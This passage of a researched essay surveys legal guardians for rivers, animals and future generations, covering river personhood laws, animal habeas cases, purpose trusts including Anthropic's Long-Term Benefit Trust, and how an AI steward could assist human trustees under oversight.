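| Whanganui River, New Zealand (law of 2017) | The river's iwi (Māori tribes) and the Crown, jointly | Te Pou Tupua, an office of two people | The Crown, through a NZ$30 million fund for the river and support for the office | Te Pou Tupua, in the river's name |
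| Atrato River, Colombia (ruling of 2016) | The president for the state, and the river communities for themselves | The environment ministry and 14 community guardians | The state for the clean-up; the community guardians depend largely on charities | The guardians and affected residents |
| Mar Menor lagoon, Spain (law of 2022) | Public authorities, local groups and research bodies | Three committees | Public authorities; a claimant who wins recovers her costs | Anyone |
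| All of nature, Ecuador (constitution of 2008) | Nobody | Whoever brings the case | The claimant, unless a public body sues | Anyone |

New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* settled a long dispute with the Whanganui iwi. The *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Bill* lists the diversion of the river's headwaters for hydroelectric power among the iwi's grievances. The Act makes the river a legal person from the mountains to the sea. An office called Te Pou Tupua serves as the river's "human face" and must act in its interests. A group of at least three people advises the office, and the Auditor-General audits it.

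The first two office-holders, the former MP Tariana Turia and the educator Turama Hawira, received three-year terms, according to Waatea News' *Turia appointed human face of Whanganui River* (2017). RNZ's *Crown and iwi appoint new 'face and voice' of Whanganui River* (2021) reported that the Crown and the iwi jointly chose Keria Ponga to replace Turia when she stepped down. Because appointments are joint, neither side can fill the office with its own people.

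The river's legal powers are narrower than its status suggests. The Act leaves existing private property rights and rights to water unchanged, so Te Pou Tupua cannot simply reclaim the diverted headwaters. Genesis Energy, which runs the hydroelectric scheme, holds one of up to 17 seats on the group that writes the river's strategy. But officials who make decisions affecting the river under certain other laws must take its status and values into account, and if they have to issue a written decision, it must state how they did so. They keep their discretion, but Te Pou Tupua can check and challenge their written explanation.

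Illegal gold miners had polluted Colombia's Atrato River with mercury and harmed the Afro-Colombian and indigenous communities along it. The country's Constitutional Court responded by making the state one of the river's guardians, although the state had failed to stop the mining. The Court partly offset this conflict of interest by giving the communities their own guardians and ordering public watchdogs to monitor compliance. But the community guardians lack the secure funding that Te Pou Tupua has and work in a region with armed groups, and some have received threats.

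Spain's law on the Mar Menor lagoon began as a citizens' petition with about 640,000 signatures, after farm fertiliser had fed algae in the lagoon and huge numbers of fish had died. A committee of 13 people, seven of them local citizens, represents the lagoon. A second committee monitors compliance with the law, and a third provides scientific advice. Anyone can also sue in the lagoon's name without waiting for a committee. The far-right party Vox challenged the law, but Spain's Constitutional Court upheld it in 2024.

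In Ecuador, the local government of Cotacachi used the constitution to protect Los Cedros, a cloud forest where a state company had permission to explore for minerals. The Constitutional Court ruled in the forest's favor in 2021 and stopped the mining. But nobody in Ecuador has an ongoing duty to watch over a particular river between lawsuits. Two foreign residents won a case in 2011 over road debris in the Vilcabamba River, then struggled to get the provincial government to finish the repairs. Because anyone can sue on a river's behalf, people who disagree about what is good for it can also bring cases in its name.

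As written, Spain's design looks the strongest for a beneficiary who can't complain, because its committees have a continuing responsibility for the lagoon and an outsider can go to court if they neglect it. An appointer who can create only one office should at least copy New Zealand's joint appointment, public audit and reserved money.

### Why two attempts failed

In March 2017 the High Court of Uttarakhand, a state in northern India, declared the Ganges and the Yamuna legal persons. It named three officials as their guardians, including the state's chief secretary and its advocate general. The state appealed, arguing that its officials could not be responsible for rivers that also flow through other states. It also asked whether families who lost relatives in a flood could sue the chief secretary for damages. India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling that July.

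Voters in Toledo, Ohio, approved the Lake Erie Bill of Rights in 2019. Five years earlier, toxins from algae had left the city without safe tap water for about three days. The measure gave the lake a right to "exist, flourish, and naturally evolve" and let any resident enforce it. *Is the Detroit River alive?* (Fornes, 2026) recounts that a farming corporation sued and a federal judge struck the measure down in 2020. The judge found it too vague for a farmer to know how much fertiliser would break the law. He also ruled that Toledo had exceeded its powers by trying to regulate a lake it shares with other cities, other states and Canada.

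Both attempts failed partly because they made a guardian responsible for more water than the appointing body controlled. The Uttarakhand court also imposed liability on guardians who had not agreed to it, whereas New Zealand's Act protects its office-holders from personal liability if they act in good faith. Toledo could have avoided the vagueness by limiting phosphorus in fertiliser. The judge noted that Madison, Wisconsin, had done this in a law that survived a challenge.

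Some English councils avoid such challenges by not creating enforceable rights. *Giving rivers a voice* (Dahnoun, 2026) reports that Bristol and twelve other local authorities have adopted a charter recognising the rights of the River Avon. The charter is a declaratory motion, so a farmer has little reason to sue over it, but the river's supporters can't sue a polluter for breaking it either.

### Whether the rivers are any cleaner

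There is little evidence that legal rights have improved the condition of a river. Most research on these rights follows court cases and institutions, and much less of it measures fish, sediment or pollution before and after the rights were granted. On the Atrato, illegal mining continued for years after the ruling. Los Cedros is the clearest success, but there the Court only had to stop a company from doing further damage. Restoring the Atrato is harder because removing mercury from a river takes money, policing and decades of work.

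Measuring a guardian's effect requires a comparison with a similar river that has no guardian. Suppose nitrate falls from 6.0 to 4.8 milligrams per litre over ten years in a river with a guardian, and from 6.2 to 5.3 in a neighbouring river without one. The first river's level fell by 1.2 milligrams per litre, but the neighbour's fell by 0.9 under the same farm rules and weather, so the guardian may have caused at most about 0.3 milligrams per litre of the drop. With only two rivers, even that difference could be chance.

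In England, a guardian might not have the data for such a comparison. Dahnoun quotes the freshwater scientist Eoghan Concannon, who says that the Environment Agency has tested rivers less often over the past two decades and that investigators have repeatedly found errors in water companies' own data. Volunteers on the Avon are now learning to sample the water themselves. Anyone planning to appoint a guardian should start sampling at least a year or two beforehand, because nobody can collect a baseline afterwards.

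### Elephants in court

People can test what animals prefer, but this has not helped animals much in American courts. The Nonhuman Rights Project, a legal campaign group, has tried to move elephants out of zoos through habeas corpus, a procedure in which a judge decides whether someone's detention is lawful. A friend can bring the case for a prisoner who can't bring it themselves.

The Nonhuman Rights Project's best-known client was Happy, an Asian elephant at the Bronx Zoo. In a 2005 experiment she looked in a mirror and touched a white cross painted on her head, which suggests that she recognised herself. The group argued that an animal this autonomous has a right to liberty. New York's highest court rejected the case in 2022 by five to two.

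The majority held that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings. They noted that the group wanted to send Happy to a sanctuary, which would be another form of confinement. They also feared that a ruling for her would unsettle farming, medical research and pet ownership, and said the legislature should decide on such a change. The dissenting judges replied that earlier courts had used habeas corpus to free enslaved people whom the law treated as property.

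Colorado's Supreme Court unanimously refused a similar petition for five elephants in 2025. It ruled that an elephant is not a person under the state's habeas law, however intelligent or social it is. A Connecticut appeal court held in 2019 that the group could not sue as the friend of three elephants, because a friend can sue only for someone who has standing.

In an earlier New York case about a chimpanzee, the judges reasoned that rights belong to those who can also bear duties. That argument is weak, because babies have rights and no duties. The worry about consequences is stronger, since a judge who freed Happy because of her intelligence would soon have to rule on similar cases about pigs. Courts elsewhere have been more willing to recognize animals' rights. In 2016 an Argentine judge granted habeas corpus to Cecilia, a chimpanzee in a zoo in Mendoza, and sent her to a sanctuary in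 Brazil. Ecuador's Constitutional Court ruled in 2022 that individual wild animals have rights, in a case about a woolly monkey called Estrellita, who had already died.

Better evidence about an elephant's mind, even from a perfect decoder of its calls, would not remove the legal obstacle in the United States, because it would not have changed the Colorado court's definition of a person. An advocate can often do more through procedures that don't require the animal to be a person. From 1992 to 2010 the Swiss canton of Zurich had an official lawyer for animals in cruelty prosecutions, although Swiss voters rejected a plan to extend the system nationwide. A 2016 Connecticut law lets judges appoint a volunteer lawyer or law student to assist the court in cruelty cases involving cats and dogs. Such an advocate could use an AI to find a pattern of neglect in ten years of veterinary records.

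### People who speak for nature in meetings

Most decisions about rivers never reach a court. In 2025 the National Infrastructure Commission for Wales, which advises the Welsh Government, appointed Elspeth Jones as a Nature Guardian for six months. She took part directly in its discussions, according to Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's *National Infrastructure Commission for Wales*. Business News Wales' *Report Urges Welsh Government to give Nature a Voice in Climate Policy* (2026) describes this as the first time a UK public body had tested such a role.

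The Commission's January 2026 report on the pilot recommends treating nature as a stakeholder in public decisions. Johannes quotes Jones as saying the experiment could "shift perspectives and challenge assumptions." This is encouraging, but she was assessing her own role. A stronger test would have compared what the commissioners intended to recommend before she spoke with what they recommended afterwards.

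The Welsh Government had refused to make nature a formal stakeholder before it could consider the pilot's findings. In an earlier letter, the deputy minister, Huw Irranca-Davies, ruled out the change "at this time" and said that adopting other countries' approach would need detailed consideration. David Clubb, who chairs the Commission, later wrote that he was optimistic the pilot would continue.

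In 2022 Faith in Nature, a British soap and shampoo company, changed its articles of association to give nature a board seat, which a human director fills. Unlike many advisers, she has a vote, but only one, and British company law still requires her to promote the company's success. If a profitable ingredient harms a wetland, she can argue and vote against using it, but she can't sue her own board on the wetland's behalf.

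Interspecies councils bring many such speakers together. John Seed and Joanna Macy developed a "council of all beings" in the 1980s. Phoebe Tickell's version always deals with a particular issue, according to Infostart. Facilitators and ecologists identify the species most affected, then assign each one a human representative. Afterwards they assess the impact of the council's decisions. At the council in Oppdal, the person speaking for a saxifrage, a small mountain plant, asked people to slow down, and the person speaking for the birch worried that there was too much birch.

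The wish for fewer birches more plausibly came from someone who has watched trees spread over open land than from considering a birch's interests, though it may be sensible. One participant, the architect Patricia Schneider-Marin, said that empathy between species, rather than figures, mattered most. A council can use such an exercise to get residents to consider a place from unfamiliar angles, but it should get its evidence about birches from an ecologist.

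### What an AI could do for a guardian

Stone wanted guardians to monitor pollution and the officials who track it. An AI suits this work well. Suppose officials make 300 written decisions a year that affect a river, under a rule like New Zealand's. Two part-time guardians can't study them all. An AI could read all 300 overnight and find the 25 that never mention the river or that reuse a paragraph from an earlier decision. The guardians would then read those 25 and 20 of the others, chosen at random, to learn what the AI misses.

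The AI could also compare a factory's reported discharges with readings downstream, draft objections before deadlines, and maintain a record of the river's condition through changes of guardian. Public audits would also work for an AI, as long as the auditor can see its instructions and logs as well as the accounts.

A guardian's legal position does not transfer to an AI. New Zealand exempts guardians from personal liability only if they act in good faith, which software cannot do. If an office relied on an AI that misread a sensor and brought a false claim against a farm, a judge would have to ask whether the people in the office had checked the AI's work. A person should therefore sign every claim and be able to explain it without the AI.

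Open standing would need more safeguards than it does now. In Spain, someone with an AI agent could draft claims against every farm around the Mar Menor in a weekend, and a badly argued case could set a precedent that hurts the lagoon. A court could reduce that risk by requiring claimants to notify the lagoon's committees first and give them, say, 30 days to join the case or object to it. A longer delay could harm the lagoon if someone were dumping waste.

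An AI also can't replace what the iwi bring to Te Pou Tupua. New Zealand's Act requires nominees to have mana (roughly, standing and authority among their people) as well as knowledge and skills. One of the values in the Act, "I am the River and the River is me", expresses the iwi's connection with the river and their responsibility to it. If the Crown replaced the iwi's nominee with a chatbot, it would take away part of what the settlement gave them, even if the chatbot had more technical knowledge of the river.

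### Whether an AI should speak as the river

An AI can help a river's guardian without pretending to be the river, but some designers want it to speak in the first person, as the ecosystem or animal it represents. In *Probing More-Than-Human Representation in Crisis Resilience Planning*, Tran, Tirado Cortes and colleagues (2026) built a voice agent that spoke as a koala. They based its instructions on interviews with specialists, then had 15 researchers in human-computer interaction question it about a bushfire. Each of three groups talked to the koala for 10 to 15 minutes. The researchers also questioned a largely motionless 3D version, which one of them saw through a headset while the others watched the same view on a large screen.

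Several participants found the koala hard to believe in, partly because it had an American accent and lectured them. They hesitated to speak while it was talking, so they talked less to one another. They thought it better suited to education than advocacy, because an advocate has to challenge people and adapt to the audience. Some questioned whether one koala could speak for a whole population, let alone other species. One warned against turning animals into "Disney characters", and others suggested a ranger might be a better speaker in some settings.

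Before they met the koala, the groups worked out ways to represent a gum tree or a platypus in a bushfire without an AI voice. One group proposed simulating fuel and heat to show the tree's effect on a fire, along with scenes of the landscape without the tree. Planners could check such a simulation against past fires, which they can't do with a koala's opinions. None of the participants were planners, and Tran and colleagues did not measure whether the koala changed anyone's decision.

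The main objection to having an AI speak as a river in the first person is that its fluency misleads people. A river has no opinions, so whoever writes the AI's instructions supplies them, and the first person hides that person's role. Daniel's family could test whether his tablet's sentences came from him, because he knows things the tablet has no information about. Nobody can run that test for a river, because it has no message to pass on. If an AI presents a low oxygen reading as "I am suffocating", a councillor who would have questioned a consultant's report may feel unable to argue with an apparent victim.

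Defenders can reply that the voice deceives nobody. Lawyers speak for companies every day, the people in Oppdal spoke as foxes and birches, and listeners understood the convention. A voice may also move people who would feel nothing on reading a table of oxygen levels. The koala study partly supports this reply, since its participants plainly knew they were talking to a chatbot. But they were experts, and the clumsy voice helped them notice, a clue that a better voice would remove. Listeners may also trust a machine more than a neighbour who is obviously guessing. One participant expected an AI to be "very factual-based" and asked how anyone would know whether it was correct.

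The objection is stronger when someone is about to make a decision. In a school or a museum, an AI that speaks as the river can do some good, and a mistake does little harm. At a planning meeting, the AI should speak about the river in the third person, as in "Oxygen at the weir fell below 4 milligrams per litre on 11 days in July." It should give the source of the readings and name the guardian who approved the statement. If that guardian wants the council to refuse the permit, she should say so herself, so that the councillors can ask her why.

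## Using trusts that serve a purpose across generations

The community guardians of the Atrato River depend largely on charities, which can stop funding them. A trust can give a guardian or an AI representative money of its own, and can keep doing so after everyone who set up the trust has died.

A person called the settlor creates a trust by transferring property to a trustee, who becomes its legal owner but must use it for somebody else. Suppose a grandmother gives her brother $50,000 to hold for her grandson Tom's education. If the brother spends it on a boat, Tom can sue him, and a judge can make him repay the money. If Tom is six, an adult can sue on his behalf.

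### The enforcement rule

Ann Cracherode left the remainder of her estate to the Bishop of Durham, to spend on whatever "objects of benevolence and liberality" he most approved of. Her relatives objected, and in *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804) the court gave them the money. Sir William Grant, the judge, held that a trust needs somebody in whose favour a court can enforce it. The bishop was willing to carry out her wishes, but if he had spent the money on his friends, nobody would have had the right to complain, and no court could have judged whether the gifts met her terms.

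That rule makes it hard to leave money in trust for a herd of cows or for the abolition of factory farming, since neither can sue. A settlor can still provide for her unborn great-grandchildren, because a court can identify them once they are born and can appoint someone to represent them until then. But a court would probably not accept "everyone who will live above this aquifer in 2150" as beneficiaries, because the group is too large and vague.

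English judges have made a few exceptions. In 1889 one of them upheld a gift of £750 a year for a dead man's horses and hounds. The trustees were allowed to look after the animals, but nobody could make them do it.

### Officials, enforcers and protectors

A charitable trust solves the problem by having a public official enforce it. In England this is the Attorney General, alongside the Charity Commission, and in the United States it is usually the state's attorney general. The purpose must benefit the public and be of a kind the law accepts, such as relieving poverty or protecting animals. A trust to protect a district's water for later residents would probably qualify. A trust whose main aim is to change the law would not qualify in England, where the House of Lords refused charitable status to an anti-vivisection society in 1947 partly for that reason. Enforcement is also limited because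 the Charity Commission oversees about 170,000 charities, so a trustee who does nothing may go unnoticed for years.

Every American state now allows pet trusts. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most states have adopted, the person who creates the trust names someone to enforce it, or a court appoints someone. The trust ends when the last animal it covers dies, and a court can reduce an excessive sum. In 2008, a judge cut the $12 million that the hotel owner Leona Helmsley had left for her dog, Trouble, to $2 million.

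Jersey and the Cayman Islands go further and allow trusts for almost any lawful purpose. In Jersey, the trust deed must provide for an enforcer, who can't also be a trustee and has a duty to take the trustee to court if necessary. The Cayman version, the STAR trust (from "special trusts alternative regime"), can serve people, purposes or both. Only an enforcer can sue the trustee of a STAR trust, so someone who receives money from the trust can't do so unless she is also an enforcer.

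A settlor can add a protector, who may be able to dismiss a trustee without proving any wrongdoing. A protector can therefore act faster than a court, but is more dangerous because she could appoint a trustee who does whatever she wants. In 2021, courts in Bermuda and Jersey disagreed about whether a protector with a veto should decide the matter afresh or only check that the trustee's decision is reasonable, so a careful settlor specifies which in the deed.

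| Arrangement | Who can take the trustee to court | Who can remove the trustee | Who can remove the enforcer or protector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charitable trust in England | The Attorney General or the Charity Commission | A court, or the Commission after an inquiry | Nobody connected with the trust, though a tribunal can review many of the Commission's decisions |
| American pet trust | The person named in the deed or appointed by a court | A court | A court, if someone with an interest in the animal's welfare asks |
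| Jersey purpose trust | The enforcer | Anyone the deed authorises, or a court | Anyone the deed authorises, or a court |
| STAR trust | Only the enforcer | Anyone the deed authorises, or a court | Anyone the deed authorises, or a court |
| Trust with a protector | Beneficiaries or an enforcer, and the protector if the deed allows it | The protector, if the deed allows it, or a court | Anyone the deed authorises, or a court in a serious case |

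An enforcer can neglect her job as easily as a trustee can. Letting the two check each other works better than adding a second enforcer, who would need watching too. The enforcer can sue the trustee, and the trustee can ask a court to replace an enforcer who never reviews the accounts. An outside body, such as a university, can fill vacancies. Neither the enforcer nor the trustee should set the other's pay. The trustee should also publish the accounts, so that anyone who notices something odd can alert the enforcer or the court.

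### How long the dead may decide

English law long prevented settlors from controlling property for ever. Under the rule against perpetuities, rights to trust property had to become definite, if at all, within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the trust began. A settlor who chose a newborn as that person might get about 110 years. Since 2010 most new English trusts have had a fixed limit of 125 years, while charitable trusts can last for ever. South Dakota abolished the rule in 1983, Delaware largely did so in 1995, and many other US states have abolished or greatly relaxed it, mainly to attract wealthy families' trusts. Jersey trusts and STAR trusts can also be perpetual.

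The classic objection to such trusts is that the dead should not rule the living. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living and "the dead have neither powers nor rights over it." Someone who sets up a trust in 2026 knows little about life in 2126, and nobody can argue with her after she dies. But Jefferson's letter was mostly about public debt, which he thought one generation had no right to leave to the next. By the same reasoning, people today shouldn't empty an aquifer that later residents will need, and a trust may be one of the few ways to stop them.

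A settlor can badly misjudge the details of a long-lasting trust, as Benjamin Franklin did in his will. He left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to lend to young tradesmen who had finished an apprenticeship, and wanted the scheme to run for 200 years. But apprenticeship declined, and the funds ran short of suitable borrowers. In 1990 the Boston fund held nearly $5 million and the Philadelphia fund a little over $2 million. A settlor can reduce the risk that a trust will outlast the customs it was designed to support by fixing a broad purpose, such as safe water for the district, and letting later generations choose the methods.

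### When the purpose becomes impossible

If a charitable purpose becomes impossible or unlawful, a court can replace it with a similar one. Lawyers call this cy-près ("as near as possible"). Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist who died in 1861, left $10,000 to turn public opinion against slavery and $2,000 to help people escape it. By the time the court decided the case in 1867, slavery was illegal throughout the United States. The judges redirected the money to educating freed people and helping poor Black residents of Boston. They struck out Jackson's gift to the campaign for women's rights because it aimed to change the law.

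Courts are much less willing to change a purpose that is merely wasteful. Beryl Buck left oil shares worth about $10 million for the needy and other charitable work in Marin County, California. A takeover then raised their value to more than $250 million. Marin was one of the richest counties in the country, so the foundation in charge asked to spend some of the money in poorer places nearby. In 1986 a judge refused, because the foundation could still spend the money in Marin. An AI steward that found a far better use for a trust's money would face the same obstacle, unless the deed gave somebody the power to change the purpose.

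Cy-près originally applied only to charities. Cayman law extends it to STAR trusts, including those whose purpose has become obsolete.

### The Patagonia Purpose Trust

In 2022 Yvon Chouinard and his family gave away Patagonia, their outdoor clothing company, then worth about $3 billion. The Patagonia Purpose Trust received all the voting shares, which were 2% of the total. It approves the company's directors and any change to the company's charter, so it can block a sale or a change of mission. The other 98% of the shares went to the Holdfast Collective, a non-profit that spends the company's spare profits on protecting nature and can also fund political campaigns.

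Critics focused on tax. Bloomberg estimated that the family would have owed more than $700 million if they had sold the company instead. The family paid about $17.5 million in gift tax on the trust's shares and got no deduction for the rest of the shares. A second concern is that family members and their advisers guide the trust. They presumably share Chouinard's values, so the arrangement won't be fully tested until people who never met him take over. The company also has no outside investors who might fight the trust for control.

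### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

*The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude AI models, describes a Delaware purpose trust with the same purpose as the company: the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic has investors, but the trust's five trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic, its board chose the first five trustees for one-year terms, and trustees now choose new ones in consultation with the company.

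The trust's power comes from a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove directors. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the trust would elect one of the five directors at first and eventually three. Anthropic announced that the trust gained its majority by appointing Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, so it has to rely on the directors it elects. On most other matters, the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public.

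Some critics think the trust is too weak. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it under terms Anthropic had not published. Anthropic has since filed the trust agreement as an exhibit, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. But the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, and thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

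Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School worry about the opposite danger, that such guardians have too much power. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) summarises their argument. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream. OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 but had to take him back after nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and the directors most concerned about safety lost their seats.

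Fried therefore likes the "kill switch", the power of a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors to end the trust. He expects it to make the trustees back down before a conflict gets out of hand. The trust's critics object to it for the same reason, because a trustee who expects to lose will not stop a dangerous product. The two failures Fried describes show that guardians can lose even when the rules are on their side, since staff and customers can leave. They don't show that having guardians did more harm than having none. Fried says that Anthropic's version is untested, and Anthropic's shares reached the stock market only in November 2026 (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

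The trust may matter more later, because the founders' special share can disappear. If fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share ends, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which slows hostile takeovers. For people not yet born, the biggest gap is enforcement. Under the 2023 terms, the company and groups of long-standing stockholders could go to court to enforce the trust. Both have money at stake, but the future people the trust should benefit had no one to enforce it specifically for them.

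### Whether an AI can be the trustee

An AI can't be a trustee or a guardian today. A trustee must be able to own property, owe duties and be sued, and the law gives those abilities only to persons. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) report in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that the law treats AI systems as objects wherever it has ruled on the matter.

Alexander and colleagues distinguish two kinds of legal person. Natural persons, such as human beings, exist whether or not the law recognises them. The law creates fictional persons, such as companies, to organise relations between people. They put river guardianships in the second group because the legal person is an organisation of people with rights and duties concerning the river, rather than the river itself.

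The same reasoning applies to forming a company and having an AI run it, the most obvious way around the rule. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that some American laws would allow a company with no human members to bind itself to a program's decisions. Even if he is right, the company would be the trustee, with the AI as its equipment. Regulators also license professional trust companies, and Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human.

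Alexander and colleagues expect this to become harder to sustain. They ask what courts will do when people want to marry their companion robots or leave them an inheritance, and they take seriously the idea of treating some advanced systems as persons. The law could change in this way during a hundred-year trust, so the deed should say that the AI does not automatically become a trustee if the law begins to allow it. Personhood alone would not make an AI a good trustee, because it would also need its own money to pay damages, and its provider could still rewrite it.

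For now, the trustee has to be a person or a licensed company, and has to make the decisions. If a trustee carefully chooses, instructs and reviews a human agent, American law usually protects her from liability for the agent's mistakes. An AI isn't a legal agent, and the law normally attributes harm done by an object to a person, so a court may treat the AI's mistake as the trustee's own. A trustee who uses an AI should make sure that her contract with the provider covers such losses.

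The deed can require the trustee to read the AI's advice and to give the enforcer written reasons when she rejects it. It should not require her to follow the advice, because whoever controlled the model would then control the trust without owing any of a trustee's duties.

### A $10 million endowment

Suppose a settlor puts $10 million into a Jersey purpose trust to protect a farming district's aquifer for whoever lives there. The trustee may spend 3% of the fund each year, or $300,000 in the first year. An AI steward reads well data and pumping permits and drafts objections. The trustee decides which ones to send. The costs below are invented.

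| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| AI steward, including data and secure hosting | $50,000 |
| Trustee, including a named person who reviews the AI's work | $90,000 |
| Enforcer, including her own budget for lawyers | $40,000 |
| Audit of the accounts | $20,000 |
| Independent tests of the AI's loyalty and accuracy | $40,000 |
| Reserve for replacing the model | $20,000 |
| Well surveys, expert reports and legal claims | $40,000 |

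The AI accounts for only a sixth of the budget, while nearly two-thirds goes to the people who supervise the AI and the trust. If the trustee dropped the AI, its tests and the reserve, she would have $110,000 a year for a hydrologist. She should choose the AI only if it would protect the aquifer better than the hydrologist could.

If investments earn 4% a year above inflation and the trustee takes her 3% at the start of each year, the fund grows about 0.9% a year (0.97 × 1.04 ≈ 1.009). After a century it is worth $24 million in today's money. If investments earn only 2%, the fund shrinks to $3.4 million over the same period. American tax law generally makes private foundations pay out about 5% a year, and at that rate the fund would fall to $3 million even with the 4% return.

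A crash is a more immediate danger. If the fund lost 40% in its first year, the next year's 3% would be about $175,000. The deed should give priority to the trustee, the enforcer and the accounts, which together cost $150,000. The remaining $25,000 or so wouldn't cover the AI and its tests, so the trustee should switch the AI off until the fund recovers.

The trustee replaces the model every four years, or sooner if the provider withdraws it. That means 25 replacements in a century. If each had a 2% chance of introducing a serious misreading of the trust's purpose, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%. The deed therefore sets these rules:

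1. The trust owns the instructions, data and decision records, and keeps them in formats that any provider's model can read.
2. The new model works on the same files as the old one for six months, without any power to act, and a person examines every important disagreement.
3. Both models answer 200 test cases that people decided when the trust began. If the trustee compared each model only with the one before it, small changes could add up unnoticed.
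4. The trustee can add new cases, but needs the enforcer's consent to retire an old one.
5. The old model doesn't choose or grade its successor.
6. The enforcer can veto the replacement. If no model passes, the trustee carries on without one.

Every 25 years, the trustee holds a public review where residents can propose new methods but can't divide up the capital. If the aquifer turns salty in 2080 and the district switches to desalinated seawater, the trustee and the enforcer may jointly decide to use the fund for the new supply. If they disagree, a court decides.

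## Settling who may appoint and instruct the representative

The settlor with $10 million chose the trustee, the enforcer and the trust's purpose herself. Owning the money entitled her to give it away, but not to speak for the people who will live above the aquifer. A neighbour could fairly ask why she, rather than the elected council, should decide how an AI represents his grandchildren.

Many others could claim the right to appoint or instruct a representative.

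| Claimant | Best ground | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Families | Closeness: they know the beneficiary's habits and usually care most | They may gain from a decision, for example through an inheritance |
| Courts | Law: a judge can hear every side and make a binding order | They act only when someone brings a case, and know the beneficiary only from evidence |
| Legislatures | Election: present citizens chose the members and can remove them | Members answer to people who vote now |
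| Indigenous communities | A long relationship with a place, often with treaty or customary rights | Members may disagree, and some may need income from the land |
| Advocacy groups | Expertise and persistence | The beneficiary can't dismiss them |
| Donors | Money that can outlast a government | They can attach conditions or stop paying |
| AI providers | Technical expertise: they can find and repair faults in the system | They profit from selling it |
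| Randomly chosen citizens | Impartiality: nobody picked them for their views | They go home afterwards, so they can't supervise anything for long |

### Authority without a vote

Most theories of representation start from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains that she identified two formal elements. Authorisation is the process by which a representative gets the position, and accountability is the ability of the people represented to punish one who fails them. Voters authorise a mayor at one election and can remove her at the next. A baby or a wetland can do neither, and people born in 2090 will be born too late to appoint or remove anyone who represents them today.

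Santos Campos (2020), in *Representing the Future*, concludes that, strictly speaking, political representation of the unborn is impossible. He would protect their interests through living children, who share some interests with future children. A girl born in 2026 will turn 74 in 2100, so a council that plans for her old age also helps many people not yet born. This approach works for water supplies and pensions, but less well for nuclear waste that stays dangerous for 100,000 years.

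Somebody can still hold a representative to account. In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, Grant and Keohane (2005) distinguish two groups who might have the right to do so: those who entrusted the power and those affected by its use. The two groups overlap for an elected mayor but are completely separate for a wetland's representative. The council that appointed the representative can dismiss it, but the wetland can't.

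Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, sees representation as a claim that somebody makes to an audience, which may accept or reject it. The claim does not require an election, and a politician, a rock star or a campaigner can make one. One of his examples is a claim "to know the wants of animals." The people described can object to the description and ask who the speaker is to tell them what they want.

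Saward's account helps explain how a campaigner can become a river's accepted voice without anyone voting for her. It doesn't show that she deserves that role, and Saward says he aims more to interpret claims to represent others than to judge them. A river can't object to such a claim, so only other people can, and councillors who want to build on its flood plain may happily accept a claim that the river will cope. Saward warns that these claims can silence the group they describe and favour elites with access to the right technology. For example, a council with a fluent AI speaking for a marsh might stop listening to the birdwatcher who has visited it for thirty years.

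### When outsiders hold power to account

If the beneficiary can't punish a bad representative, somebody else can do it for them, as when an inspector fines a care home whose residents can't complain. Rubenstein calls this surrogate accountability in *Accountability in an unequal world* (2007). She considers it usually inferior to ordinary accountability, but it is the only kind available to babies and rivers.

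The outsiders may want something different from the people they are trying to help. *Accountability-by-proxy in transnational non-state governance* examines schemes to protect workers in poorer countries. Most of these schemes rely partly on consumers and activists to hold managers to account, and some of the resulting policies appear unwelcome to the workers.

*The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation* (Rubenstein, 2014) gives a more serious example. Two campaign groups, ENOUGH and Global Witness, helped write the section of a 2010 American law meant to stop the mineral trade from financing conflict in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Critics predicted that companies would leave the country and put miners out of work. Rubenstein thinks this largely happened, although ENOUGH disagrees. Congolese organisations estimated that the law had significantly harmed 5 to 12 million miners and dependants,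 none of whom could dismiss either group.

Rubenstein argues that international advocacy groups are often second-best representatives, because the people affected can't punish them and the groups may know too little about local conditions. The groups should therefore keep asking whether to step back and support somebody better placed. The same rule would suit an AI representative. Its mandate should specify who would be a better representative and when that person takes over, for example when a child becomes competent to instruct a lawyer.

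Jane Mansbridge, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also summarises, recommends that where punishment works badly, people should take more care to select someone who already has their own reasons to do what the represented want, then ask that person to explain their decisions. By this test, a niece who visits every week would be a better instructor than a bank. An AI can't pass the test by itself, because its provider can change how it behaves.

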